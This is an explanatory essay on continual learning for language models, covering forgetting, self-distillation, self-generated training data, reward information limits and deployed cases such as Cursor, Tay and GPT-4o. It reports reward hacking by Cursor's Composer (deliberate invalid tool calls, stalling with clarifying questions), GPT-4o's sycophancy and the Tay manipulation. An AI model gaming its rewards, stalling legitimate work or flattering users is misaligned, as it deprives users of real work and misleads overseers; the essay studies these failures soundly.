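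Luo and colleagues challenge the claim that reinforcement learning resists forgetting. They suspected that earlier studies of image-and-text models had used tasks so old that the models had probably seen similar material in pretraining. They assembled five datasets from 2025, covering medical images, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts, and trained models on them one after another. Standard reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting.

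Their explanation is that a small change on the new task doesn't guarantee a small change on an old one. They prove a bound that uses divergence on the *old* task:

drop in average score ≤ *B* √(*H D*/2)

*B* is the range of possible scores, *H* is the longest permitted answer in tokens, and *D* is the average divergence per token, measured on old prompts. With scores from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, *D* would have to stay below 0.0001 to guarantee that the score drops by no more than 0.1. Forgetting may be much smaller than this worst case, but a developer who checks only the invoices can't use the bound to show that the assistant still answers tax law questions soundly.

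One method limits how much a model changes, without storing old data, by penalising further movement in the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It is similar to elastic weight consolidation (EWC) but takes less computation. In reported tests, it consistently reduced forgetting across three model sizes without preventing new learning.

### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning can be slow because a long attempt may produce a single score, which gives little information about which of its hundreds of tokens caused the success. Self-distillation gets more information from the same attempt. One copy of the model, the student, answers normally. The other, the teacher, is given the same conversation with extra help in its context window, such as a correct solution or a comment on the mistake. For each token the student wrote, training moves the student's probabilities towards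 the teacher's. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a version in which the extra help is a demonstration of the task.

For the invoicing assistant, the teacher could read the clerk's note about public bodies, and the student would gradually learn to write the same invoices as the teacher without seeing the note. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a model trained with self-distillation learned three subjects in turn without falling below its starting level.

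In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested continual learning in a setting closer to deployment. Their system, CLaaS ("continual learning as a service"), trains an agent while it works. It stores the agent's conversations and scores, uses them to train a LoRA adapter, and loads the updated adapter into the running model. GRPO doesn't fit this setting because it compares several attempts at the same task, and a deployed agent usually can't retry a task.

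The test used Qwen3-8B. In each of 100 scenarios, the model had to keep to a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, adapting its approach as the defence improved. An automatic check scored every attempt. The researchers divided the scenarios into five groups and measured how often the defence succeeded:

| Method | Success on later groups before training on them (%) | Loss on earlier groups (points) | Final success on all groups (%) |
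|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Earlier examples in the context window | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that can learn from a single attempt. Both improved the model considerably, while examples in the context window didn't help. Self-distillation produced a large gain after only a few scenarios, which is the best evidence here that weight updates can work quickly on a live stream of experience.

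Part of the reason was replay, which means the system trained on each conversation several times before discarding it. With REINFORCE++, results improved as the researchers let conversations stay in use for up to 25 updates. At 50 updates, training became unstable with REINFORCE++ but remained stable with self-distillation. The REINFORCE++ model had by then changed so much that the stored conversations no longer reflected how it would behave.

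However, the measure of forgetting covered only earlier scenarios of the same kind, so the table wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at arithmetic or translation. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, tested the same form of self-distillation across four subjects and got nearly the opposite result.

One study compared self-distillation with GRPO by using each to train a model on mathematics, then science, tool use and programming. After the first stage, self-distillation had raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO had raised it to 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, the self-distilled model had fallen back to 34.4% in mathematics. It scored 9.9% on tool use, down from 48.9% before any training. The model trained with GRPO improved less at each stage but finished above the original model in every category.

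A teacher that gives detailed feedback on every token also passes on its faults. Here the teacher is a version of the student, so faults can pass back and forth between them. In one variant, the teacher's weights closely followed the student's, and the model's performance fell to near zero after the third subject. In a separate test on mathematics, it helped to update the teacher only at intervals and hold it fixed in between, and accuracy on the competition problems rose from 34.4% to 55.0%.

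The two studies don't directly contradict each other. CLaaS covered one type of task, where learning from one attack was likely to help against the next, while Wang and colleagues moved the model from one subject to another. They also used GRPO, which requires several attempts at each problem, and CLaaS ruled out repeated attempts. Together, the studies suggest that self-distillation can quickly make an assistant better at one job, but that a developer shouldn't rely on it to preserve the assistant's other abilities.

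### Models that write their own training data

A model that trains on a single sentence, such as "public bodies get 60 days", may learn to repeat it without applying it to a hospital. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, full fine-tuning and LoRA worked much better on documents expanded into many varied versions than on paraphrases of isolated facts.

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trains a model to write its own fine-tuning material. When the model receives new information, it writes a "self-edit", which might restate the information and spell out its consequences. Software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit and tests the copy. If the copy does better, reinforcement learning makes self-edits of that kind more likely. The invoicing assistant might learn to turn the clerk's correction into several worked cases, including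 one about a private clinic that still gets 30 days.

The reward depends on the result of an update, so the system has to carry out each update to calculate its reward. Trying five self-edits for each of 1,000 documents would take 5,000 small training runs, each followed by a test. A person or program must also supply test questions that show whether the model learned the right thing.

SEAL improves the data a model trains on, whereas EWC and replay protect what the model already knows. SEAL's self-edits still change the weights through fine-tuning, so they can overwrite older knowledge. A developer could include tests of old abilities in the reward, but would have to run them for every candidate self-edit. Otherwise, the developer would have to combine SEAL with another method, such as EWC or replay, to protect that knowledge.

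### Parts that learn at different speeds

The theory of complementary learning systems in the brain suggests building a network whose parts change at different rates. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google treat a model as a set of nested learning processes, each updating at its own rate. The fast parts respond to the current text, while the slower parts accumulate what remains useful over longer periods.

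If a slow part updates once per thousand examples, using their average gradient, a single mistaken correction contributes only a thousandth of the step, while a pattern that appears in most of the examples keeps most of its effect. The fast part can store exceptions in the meantime. This would suit the clerk's firm, where one customer's special terms should take effect immediately but shouldn't change how the assistant writes every invoice.

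Slow learning by itself doesn't prevent forgetting. In the two-weight network, smaller steps on task B still lead to (0, 1), but take longer to get there. Unless the slow part keeps training on old material, it will eventually adapt to the new material alone, so the design could complement replay.

Test-time training takes the fast end of this idea furthest. The model trains on the input itself before it answers, with no need for anyone to label it. For text, it can practise predicting the words it has just read. A set of fast weights *W* then changes with each new piece of text *x*:

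*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓ(*W*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

The fast weights stay the same size however long the text gets, so they can serve as a compressed alternative to a growing context window. Fallah and colleagues contrast this with their own system, which learns from what happened after the model acted. For example, a model can use test-time training to take in a long contract, but it won't learn from the contract that the customer rejected yesterday's invoice.

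How long the model retains what it learned depends on whether the software keeps the fast weights *W* after the session ends. If the software discards them, the effect resembles in-context learning, even though some weights have changed. If it keeps them, later text can overwrite them, and the developer has to deal with forgetting again.

### Larger models and longer sequences

Developers already repeatedly update frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Lin and colleagues point out that a modern language model goes through several rounds of pretraining and later training, and it can do far more at the end than at the start. Large models can therefore gain abilities over successive rounds without losing everything they knew. But in those rounds the developer controls the data, can mix in old material and can discard a bad version.

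Most tests of methods for continual learning have used much smaller models and fairly short sequences:

| Study | Model size (weights) | What the model learned | Where researchers looked for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts or 1,824 passages in sequence | General questions and common-sense reasoning |
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.5 billion | One medical subject | General trivia and ordinary text |
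| *RL's Razor* | 3 billion (language), 7 billion (robot) | One new task at a time | Six general tests for language, other movements for the robot |
| Fallah and colleagues | 8 billion | 100 scenarios of one kind | Earlier scenarios of the same kind |

Only the first of these studies tested more than a thousand successive lessons, and its lessons were facts rather than skills. In 2025, *RL's Razor* listed behaviour at frontier scale as an open question. A larger model may have more room for new knowledge and so could do better, but a good result on a model with 1.3 billion weights can't show that it would.

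Small losses also accumulate, and a central model that updated once a minute would make more than 500,000 updates in a year. With the sparse method, the model's score on general questions fell by 11% over 1,000 facts. If each further 1,000 facts reduced the remaining score by the same share, the model would retain 31% of its original score after 10,000 facts. The losses might level off instead, since the most easily overwritten knowledge may be lost first. Testing this would require a much longer run.

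Replay could limit the losses over such a run, but the model would also need to keep its ability to learn, called plasticity. Jiang and colleagues list declining plasticity under repeated updates as one of three main obstacles for companies that adapt models to their industries. They reviewed more than 20 such models and found that developers rarely turn their methods into update procedures that others could reuse.

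Methods that update a model's weights face another obstacle when a better model comes out. A company that has spent a year training its experience into one model can't copy the changed weights into a successor with a different structure. It can keep the old model or teach the new one the job again. Stored notes are easier to carry over, and so are the original training examples if the company has kept them.

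## What can a model learn from in real work?

When the clerk changes 30 days to 60 on the council's invoice, the assistant gets unusually good feedback, because the correction arrives at once, concerns a single line and includes the right answer. Much of what people learn at work comes from poorer evidence. A lawyer loses a case after two years and can't tell whether another witness would have saved it. A shop owner cuts prices in a month when sales would have risen anyway. A model that never forgot anything would still have this problem, because a weight update needs some signal of which behaviour to strengthen.

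### How much a pass or fail reveals

Reinforcement learning can work with a single fact about a long attempt, namely whether it succeeded. Information theory limits how much that fact can teach. One bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, learning the result gives it on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1−*p*) log₂(1−*p*) bits

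A model that sees the correct answer instead gets −log₂ *p* bits, assuming that only one answer is correct:

| Chance of success | Bits from a pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |

A model learns least from pass-or-fail results when it is new to a job and nearly always fails, because another failure adds little information. At that stage, it would learn a great deal from a demonstration.

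When a task is graded only pass or fail, a longer attempt gives the model even less information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model gains about 3 bits from each token of text during most of pretraining. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text would provide about 30,000 bits, whereas a pass-or-fail grade on an attempt of the same length provides at most one bit.

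Yet reinforcement learning works much better on language models than this comparison suggests. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, notes that as few as ten training steps can produce strong gains. It says this is because most of the bits in pretraining concern details that hardly matter to the task, such as which of two synonyms comes next, while the few bits from a result are all about success. This implies that a few relevant bits can improve a model that already succeeds sometimes, but can't teach it a subject from nothing. An assistant that already writes decent payment reminders could improve this way, but one that has never won a negotiation would have almost no successes to learn from.

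### Which action earned the result

Suppose the assistant spends three weeks trying to get the council to pay a late invoice. It adds the missing order number, sends a polite reminder, then a rude one, and the council pays. The order number may have solved the problem, or the council may have reached its monthly payment date. Working out which actions caused an outcome is called credit assignment.

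The basic form of reinforcement learning used on language models doesn't try to work this out for each attempt. It changes the weights in proportion to

(*R* − *b*) Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

Here *R* is the result, *b* is the average result, and π is the probability the model gave to action *a*ₜ in situation *s*ₜ. The factor (*R* − *b*) is the same for every action, so a better-than-average result strengthens the rude reminder and the order number equally. Over many attempts, the useless actions appear in failures as often as in successes, so the changes to their probabilities cancel out.

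An assistant may need many attempts to learn which of its choices matters. Suppose each dispute involves 100 choices and only one affects the outcome, with the better option raising the chance of payment from 40% to 60%. If the assistant tries both options equally often and the other choices vary independently, the difference in payment rates reaches three standard errors after about 216 disputes. With a weaker test, the assistant would risk mistaking one of the 99 irrelevant choices for the important one. A firm with one such dispute a month would need 18 years. With a simulator that could return to the moment of the choice and try both options repeatedly, the assistant might find the answer in an afternoon.

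Late results are also a problem if the model has changed in the meantime. Training works best on attempts by the current version of the model, and *How Can LLM RL Work* describes language models as extremely sensitive to stale data. In the CLaaS experiments, one algorithm became unstable when conversations stayed in use for 50 updates. A system that updated hourly would make 50 updates in about two days, long before the council paid.

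### A sense of how things are going

People usually start learning before they see the final result. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever gave the example of a teenager learning to drive, who senses almost immediately how badly the lesson is going and corrects mistakes without an external teacher. He thinks people have an internal "value function" that is remarkably robust, with exceptions such as addiction.

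In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates the eventual result from the current situation:

V(*s*) = E[*R* | *s*]

If the assistant estimates a 70% chance of payment before the rude reminder and 40% after the council's irritated reply, the value has fallen by 0.3. Training can then discourage the reminder immediately, regardless of whether the council eventually pays. The changes over the whole attempt add up to the final result minus the first estimate, so an accurate value function divides the credit among the steps. In Sutskever's chess example, a player who loses a piece knows that something has gone wrong long before the game ends. Similarly, a model could abandon an unpromising proof after a thousand steps and learn not to try that approach again.

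If the assistant learns this estimate only from paid and unpaid invoices, however, the shortage of results limits the value function too. Patel raised a related problem from the developers of DeepSeek R1, who found it hard to judge an unfinished attempt because a model may pursue a wrong idea and then turn back. *How Can LLM RL Work* also reports that value functions have performed worse on language models than simpler methods. Sutskever expects deep learning to overcome this. He also thinks a model could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. But at a firm with one dispute a month, a model that learns more slowly may not learn anything useful.

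Evolution may supply part of the human value function through emotions. Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. He remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Inherited instincts probably can't fully explain how well people learn, because people are also good at learning mathematics and programming, which didn't exist for most of human evolution. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning. He said he had ideas about what it was but couldn't discuss them, so outsiders can't assess them.

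### Work that cannot be repeated

In the June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why agents that operate ordinary computer programs had progressed more slowly than coding agents, even though their results are easy to check, since an order has either arrived or it hasn't. Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies can attempt it in parallel from an identical starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents the same software project with the same missing feature, but can't have them all practise buying something on Amazon, because the company would detect and block them.

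Developers can build imitations of Amazon, Slack or Gmail for agents to practise on. Patel found this slow and laborious, but expected it to become easy once AI could write accurate copies itself. Agents have no such copy to practise on when the task is winning an election, building a company or arguing a case in court. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun a campaign with one speech changed to see whether the change mattered. A model would have to learn to do such work well from a small amount of experience that can't be repeated.

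Patel therefore thinks AI companies are wasting their best source of data. He estimates that they use 30–50% of their computation to serve users, which does almost nothing to improve the model. Deployment shows what organisations really do, what they want from a model and where it fails. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more classroom exercises but is never allowed to take an internship.

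This overstates the waste somewhat, since developers use feedback to train later versions. Customers also withhold data, and Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that AI companies win business by promising never to train on their customers' data. Even a complete record would not solve the credit problem, because it would show that the council paid after a rude reminder but not what would have happened after a polite one.

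### A job that keeps changing

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning hides this difficulty. It usually treats the world as a set of situations that an agent can revisit, with fixed rules for what follows each action. The agent can then find the best policy and stop learning. They prefer a description in which the next observation *o* depends on the entire history *h* as well as the latest action *a*:

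*o* ~ *e*(*h*, *a*)

Every action lengthens the history, so the agent never meets exactly the same situation twice. Behdin and colleagues identify four reasons why a deployed system should expect change:

1. Its own actions alter its surroundings. An assistant that sends constant reminders may teach the council to ignore them.
2. Conditions change independently of it, as when seasons turn, machinery wears out or a government introduces new rules.
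3. Its goals change. The firm may decide that keeping a customer matters more than prompt payment.
4. It meets situations that its training didn't cover, including rare disasters that it wrongly treats as impossible.

These changes make slow learning much less useful. If an assistant needed 18 years of disputes to identify the best approach, some of those disputes would have involved council staff who had since retired and software that no longer existed.

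Behdin and colleagues use a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts to show why a system may need to keep learning. A policy trained beforehand and then frozen fails as friction increases, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. They acknowledge that some systems can stop learning, such as a checkers program that has solved the game. They also accept periodic retraining as a form of adaptation, but object that people usually still decide when and how the system changes.

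The pendulum is a much easier case than the council because its performance is simple to measure. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to "measurable deployment", where a trustworthy reward remains available after release. When rewards come too late, they suggest learning from changes in the estimated value of each situation, which again requires a good value function. They concede that their kind of agent has nothing to learn from when no reward is available. They give a strong reason to keep learning where feedback is good, but they don't explain how a model would learn the jobs that worry Patel.

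### How many examples does a learner need?

When evidence is scarce and changing, a model's success depends on its sample efficiency, which is how much it learns from each example. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on Patel's website, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. It also compares a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice with the data used to train self-driving cars. It puts the teenager ahead in sample efficiency by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, even counting the teenager's 16 years of everyday physical experience.

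That factor is a poor measure of how a pretrained model learns, as the essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* explains. The teenager has had two decades of preparation, while many AI systems in such comparisons start from random weights. If the factor did apply to ordinary work, even a million copies of a model would need at least nine years to master 1,000 jobs.

That essay cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who changed the graphics of a simple video game so that people couldn't recognise familiar things such as ladders and monsters. With the main visual clues about objects hidden, players took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of less than two, and their exploration became almost random. A learning program tested on a similar game performed almost as well without most of these clues, because it had never used them. Much of the human advantage therefore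 came from prior knowledge.

Byrnes, who doubts that language models can learn open-ended subjects, replied that no existing algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. The essay's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of one existing method could match a human driver, given about two years of varied real driving. That would narrow the gap with human learners, but two years of driving is still far more than a teenager needs.

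Larger models learn more from each example, but existing scaling laws suggest that size alone won't close the gap. A common formula for a model's loss is

L = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the error that no model could remove. Suppose a developer splits computation optimally between model size and data, then makes the model infinitely large, so the second term disappears. With the published values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the model reaches the same loss with about 8.5 times less data. *The data black hole* rounds this to ten and concludes that people must learn differently. The formula describes one family of training methods, so it doesn't rule out a better algorithm.

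For deployment, the important comparison is between how people and pretrained models learn new skills, since both already have broad background knowledge. The same essay claims that, for each new skill, a model still needs at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and scoring guides, followed by hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. A trained programmer can learn another language without a hundred teachers. Developers can do this kind of training for common skills, but not for dealing with one firm's customers, because there aren't hundreds of experts on those customers or thousands of identical disputes to practice on.

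### Can simulated practice replace the real thing?

AI companies hope to avoid the problem by training models on so many simulated tasks that they acquire general skill at planning, recovering from mistakes and learning new work. Patel would test this idea by asking whether such a model, placed in Texas in 1948, could give Lyndon Johnson better advice on winning his Senate race than he could come up with himself. If it could, it wouldn't need thousands of elections to practise on.

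Some evidence supports the companies, such as GPT-6 Astra's reported score in the unfamiliar but self-contained environments of ARC-AGI-3. In robotics, Behdin and colleagues cite work that reduced the real attempts needed to learn grasping from 580,000 to 5,000. Simulated practice can evidently replace much of the real practice, but robots still needed some real attempts, partly because simulators don't reproduce friction, wear and lighting accurately.

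Other evidence suggests that practice transfers less well to messier work. Sutskever described coding models that fix one bug by introducing another, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a classmate who practised for 100. He also suspects that companies choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. If so, the training would generalise less than high scores suggest, and choosing better tasks might help.

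Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, agrees with Patel. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. Coding is among the easiest kinds of work to check, so automatic grading is likely to be even less reliable for simulated politics or business. He also argues that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Customers' reactions to a new product, for example, don't exist until someone offers it to them, so even a perfectly efficient learner couldn't extract them from old records.

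Forethought, a research organisation, agrees that reinforcement learning has generalised only to a limited extent so far, but distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network that has learned chess can't play Go. The transformer, designed for text, also works for images and robot control. AI researchers inside a data centre might therefore discover an algorithm that learns real jobs as efficiently as people do. If 1,000 people in each job then recorded their work for four months, the algorithm would have more than 300 years of experience in each job to learn from.

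Reed doubts that researchers could choose the right algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought proposes developing the algorithm on some digital tasks, then testing it on very different digital tasks and a few real ones. That could show whether an algorithm needs fewer examples. Testing whether it copes with results that take years would be much harder, since a realistic test would also take years. Forethought's plan also depends on AI first automating AI research, an assumption the deployment argument is meant to avoid.

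### Learning without waiting for a result

A model can also learn from everything that happens before a result arrives. If the assistant predicts that the council will answer within a week and the answer takes three, the assistant has learned something about the council, whether or not the invoice is ever paid. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) proposes a design that combines this kind of learning with trial and error.

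Their System A learns by observing and predicting. It can use abundant data, but has trouble telling causes from coincidences. System B learns by acting. It can discover new solutions and test causes, but usually needs a large number of attempts. System A could predict the likely effects of an action, which would leave System B fewer options to try. System B could also seek out the observations that would teach System A most. For example, the assistant might ask the council's accounts office a question because it was unsure how invoices moved through the building, even if the answer didn't help get that day's invoice paid.

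A third component, System M, would decide when to observe, act, plan or replay stored experience. It would monitor signals such as uncertainty and prediction error, and route data between the other two systems. Engineers now make most of these decisions when they design a training process. Dupoux and colleagues compare System M to the instincts that make infants attend to faces and voices, and they propose fixing its rules in advance instead of letting each agent learn them.

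The design addresses the shortage of feedback more directly than more practice tasks would, but Dupoux and colleagues call it a blueprint that needs substantial further work. Finding good rules for System M would also be difficult. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* explains that the proposed method would run agents through millions of simulated lifetimes and keep the rules that produced the fastest and most reliable learners. This would require simulators that run faster than real time and reproduce social behaviour as well as physics. Building a simulator that accurate for a town council would require solving much of Patel's problem first.

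## Which deployed systems already learn from their users?

Programming tools get quick, plentiful feedback, unlike an assistant chasing a late invoice. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion within seconds and may delete bad code within the hour. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses this feedback to update its models' weights several times a day while people are using them.

### Cursor's two programming models

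Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. As Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains, the system handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a great deal of data on which suggestions people want. It uses this data in reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

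0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of success. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

Stale data is a problem here too, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can collect data for the next update. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Cursor received about 33 million requests every two hours.

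The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. Programmers probably welcomed that, but the figures don't show that the model got better at writing code.

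Acceptance can also be a misleading target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company first optimised its own assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub also began to count how many of the accepted characters stayed in the code. This second measure excludes a line that a programmer accepts but deletes a minute later, which the acceptance rate counts as a success.

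By March 2026 Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens from real sessions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights and tests the updated model for significant drops in performance, using its own CursorBench among other tests. If the results are good, it releases the model. The cycle takes about five hours.

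Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model's response delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates, the margins of error or the number of updates behind these gains, so it's hard to judge how fast the model was learning. They do say the reward signal is noisy and progress requires large batches of data. The model learns little from each interaction, but Cursor makes up for this with a very large number of users. In the deployment argument, a very large number of copies would serve a similar purpose.

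Composer also learned ways to improve its reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Another exploit was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, with no penalty for code it hadn't written, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Good programmers ask questions too, but this reward never gave the model an incentive to stop asking and start editing. Without intervention, it would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

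Jackson and colleagues think live training makes this sort of cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work isn't done. Both of their examples partly support this, but engineers still had to identify each fault and fix the reward by hand.

Cursor's Composer is a borderline case between live learning and periodic retraining. Cursor tests each version before release, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person makes the final decision to release it.

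These systems are also specialists. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that the company cares about only one task, software engineering inside Cursor, and wants to use all of the model's capacity for it. This allows the model to be smaller and cost much less to run. Such specialization resembles Sutskever's prediction that competition would produce specialists, and it means Composer's success is not evidence that the same loop could teach one model every job.

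Cursor also still makes ordinary releases rather than relying on live training alone. It credits the improvements in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. Composer 2 and 2.5 both build on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5.

Experience from Cursor may now have some influence on a general model. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI has bought Cursor, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI said it trained Grok 4.5 "alongside Cursor". It is unclear from that phrase whether Cursor's users supplied any of the training data.

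Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and products that people see online, have learned from live behaviour for decades. They typically estimate how likely a user is to click on each item, show the most promising ones, and train on whether the user clicked. Some update their weights almost continuously. They have learned from billions of people and can predict what someone will watch next better than most of that person's friends could. But the training target matters as much as the amount of data. In 2012, YouTube announced that it would favour videos that people kept watching over videos that merely attracted clicks, which a misleading title could do. These systems also influence their own training data, because users can't click on a video they are never shown. Their long history is a reason not to assume that huge amounts of experience lead to general ability, since a system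 trained only to predict clicks gets better at that task.

### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Microsoft's promise on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Users soon got it to post pro-Nazi messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets. That is about 100 a minute, too many for staff to read before they appeared.

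In Microsoft's apology for Tay, Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one, and Lee accepted full responsibility. He didn't explain how the attack worked. PC World reports that many people believe users told Tay to "repeat after me" and it then added their phrases to its vocabulary.

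A program can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything, and Tay would have learned only if it later used the sentence with someone else. Some of its other answers may not have been learned either. Tay gave almost identical replies to several tweets about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, which led the website Gizmodo to suspect that Microsoft had written them in advance. Microsoft didn't disclose which part of the system changed or how often. Writers often cite Tay as proof that learning from the public is dangerous. It does show how quickly hostile users will attack a system that invites them to teach it, but it's much weaker evidence about any particular method of learning.

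### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published a far more detailed account of a ChatGPT failure that didn't involve an attack. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

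GPT-4o changed through periodic updates rather than by learning in real time. OpenAI had issued five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with a new round of training followed by tests and a decision to release. The April version combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

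In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval counts half as much as quality, the honest answer wins by 1.25 to 1.15. If they count equally, the flattering answer wins by 1.6 to 1.5. The developer has changed only how much approval counts relative to quality, not how users or the quality measure rate the answers.

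OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. The model generally did well on standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users, and later called that decision wrong.

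The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence used in training. A model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on the test. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's earlier explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, a user may enjoy hearing that a rash decision is brave, then regret the decision a month later.

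This also weakens the argument that real users make cheating hard to get away with. Cursor's users noticed missing code because they needed it. However, people who receive pleasant but bad advice may reward it, and their feedback then strengthens the fault.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A system that updates every five hours would have updated nine more times in the two days before OpenAI understood what was wrong. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good, but these safeguards depend on updates being shipped as releases that can be blocked.

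### How often do general models change?

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any frontier laboratory updates a general model's weights from live use without a separate release. Jiang and colleagues describe companies' deployed models as a series of versions, each with its own cycle of updating and release. In November, Noeri, a new company founded by two Stanford professors, promised to fix the problem of models not learning from use, and in December another new company, Devotion AI Labs, did the same, according to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026). Both companies sell a remedy, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but their description fits the independent accounts.

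Some people at the laboratories had expected faster progress. In January, Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Whether that has happened depends on what counts as satisfying. Assistants now remember far more about their users, but no laboratory has announced a general model that updates its weights as it works.

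The lack of an announcement doesn't prove that a model hasn't been updated. OpenAI didn't announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes contained too little information. OpenAI has promised to do better, but a laboratory could still start updating its models much more often, and outsiders could tell only from changes in how the models behaved.

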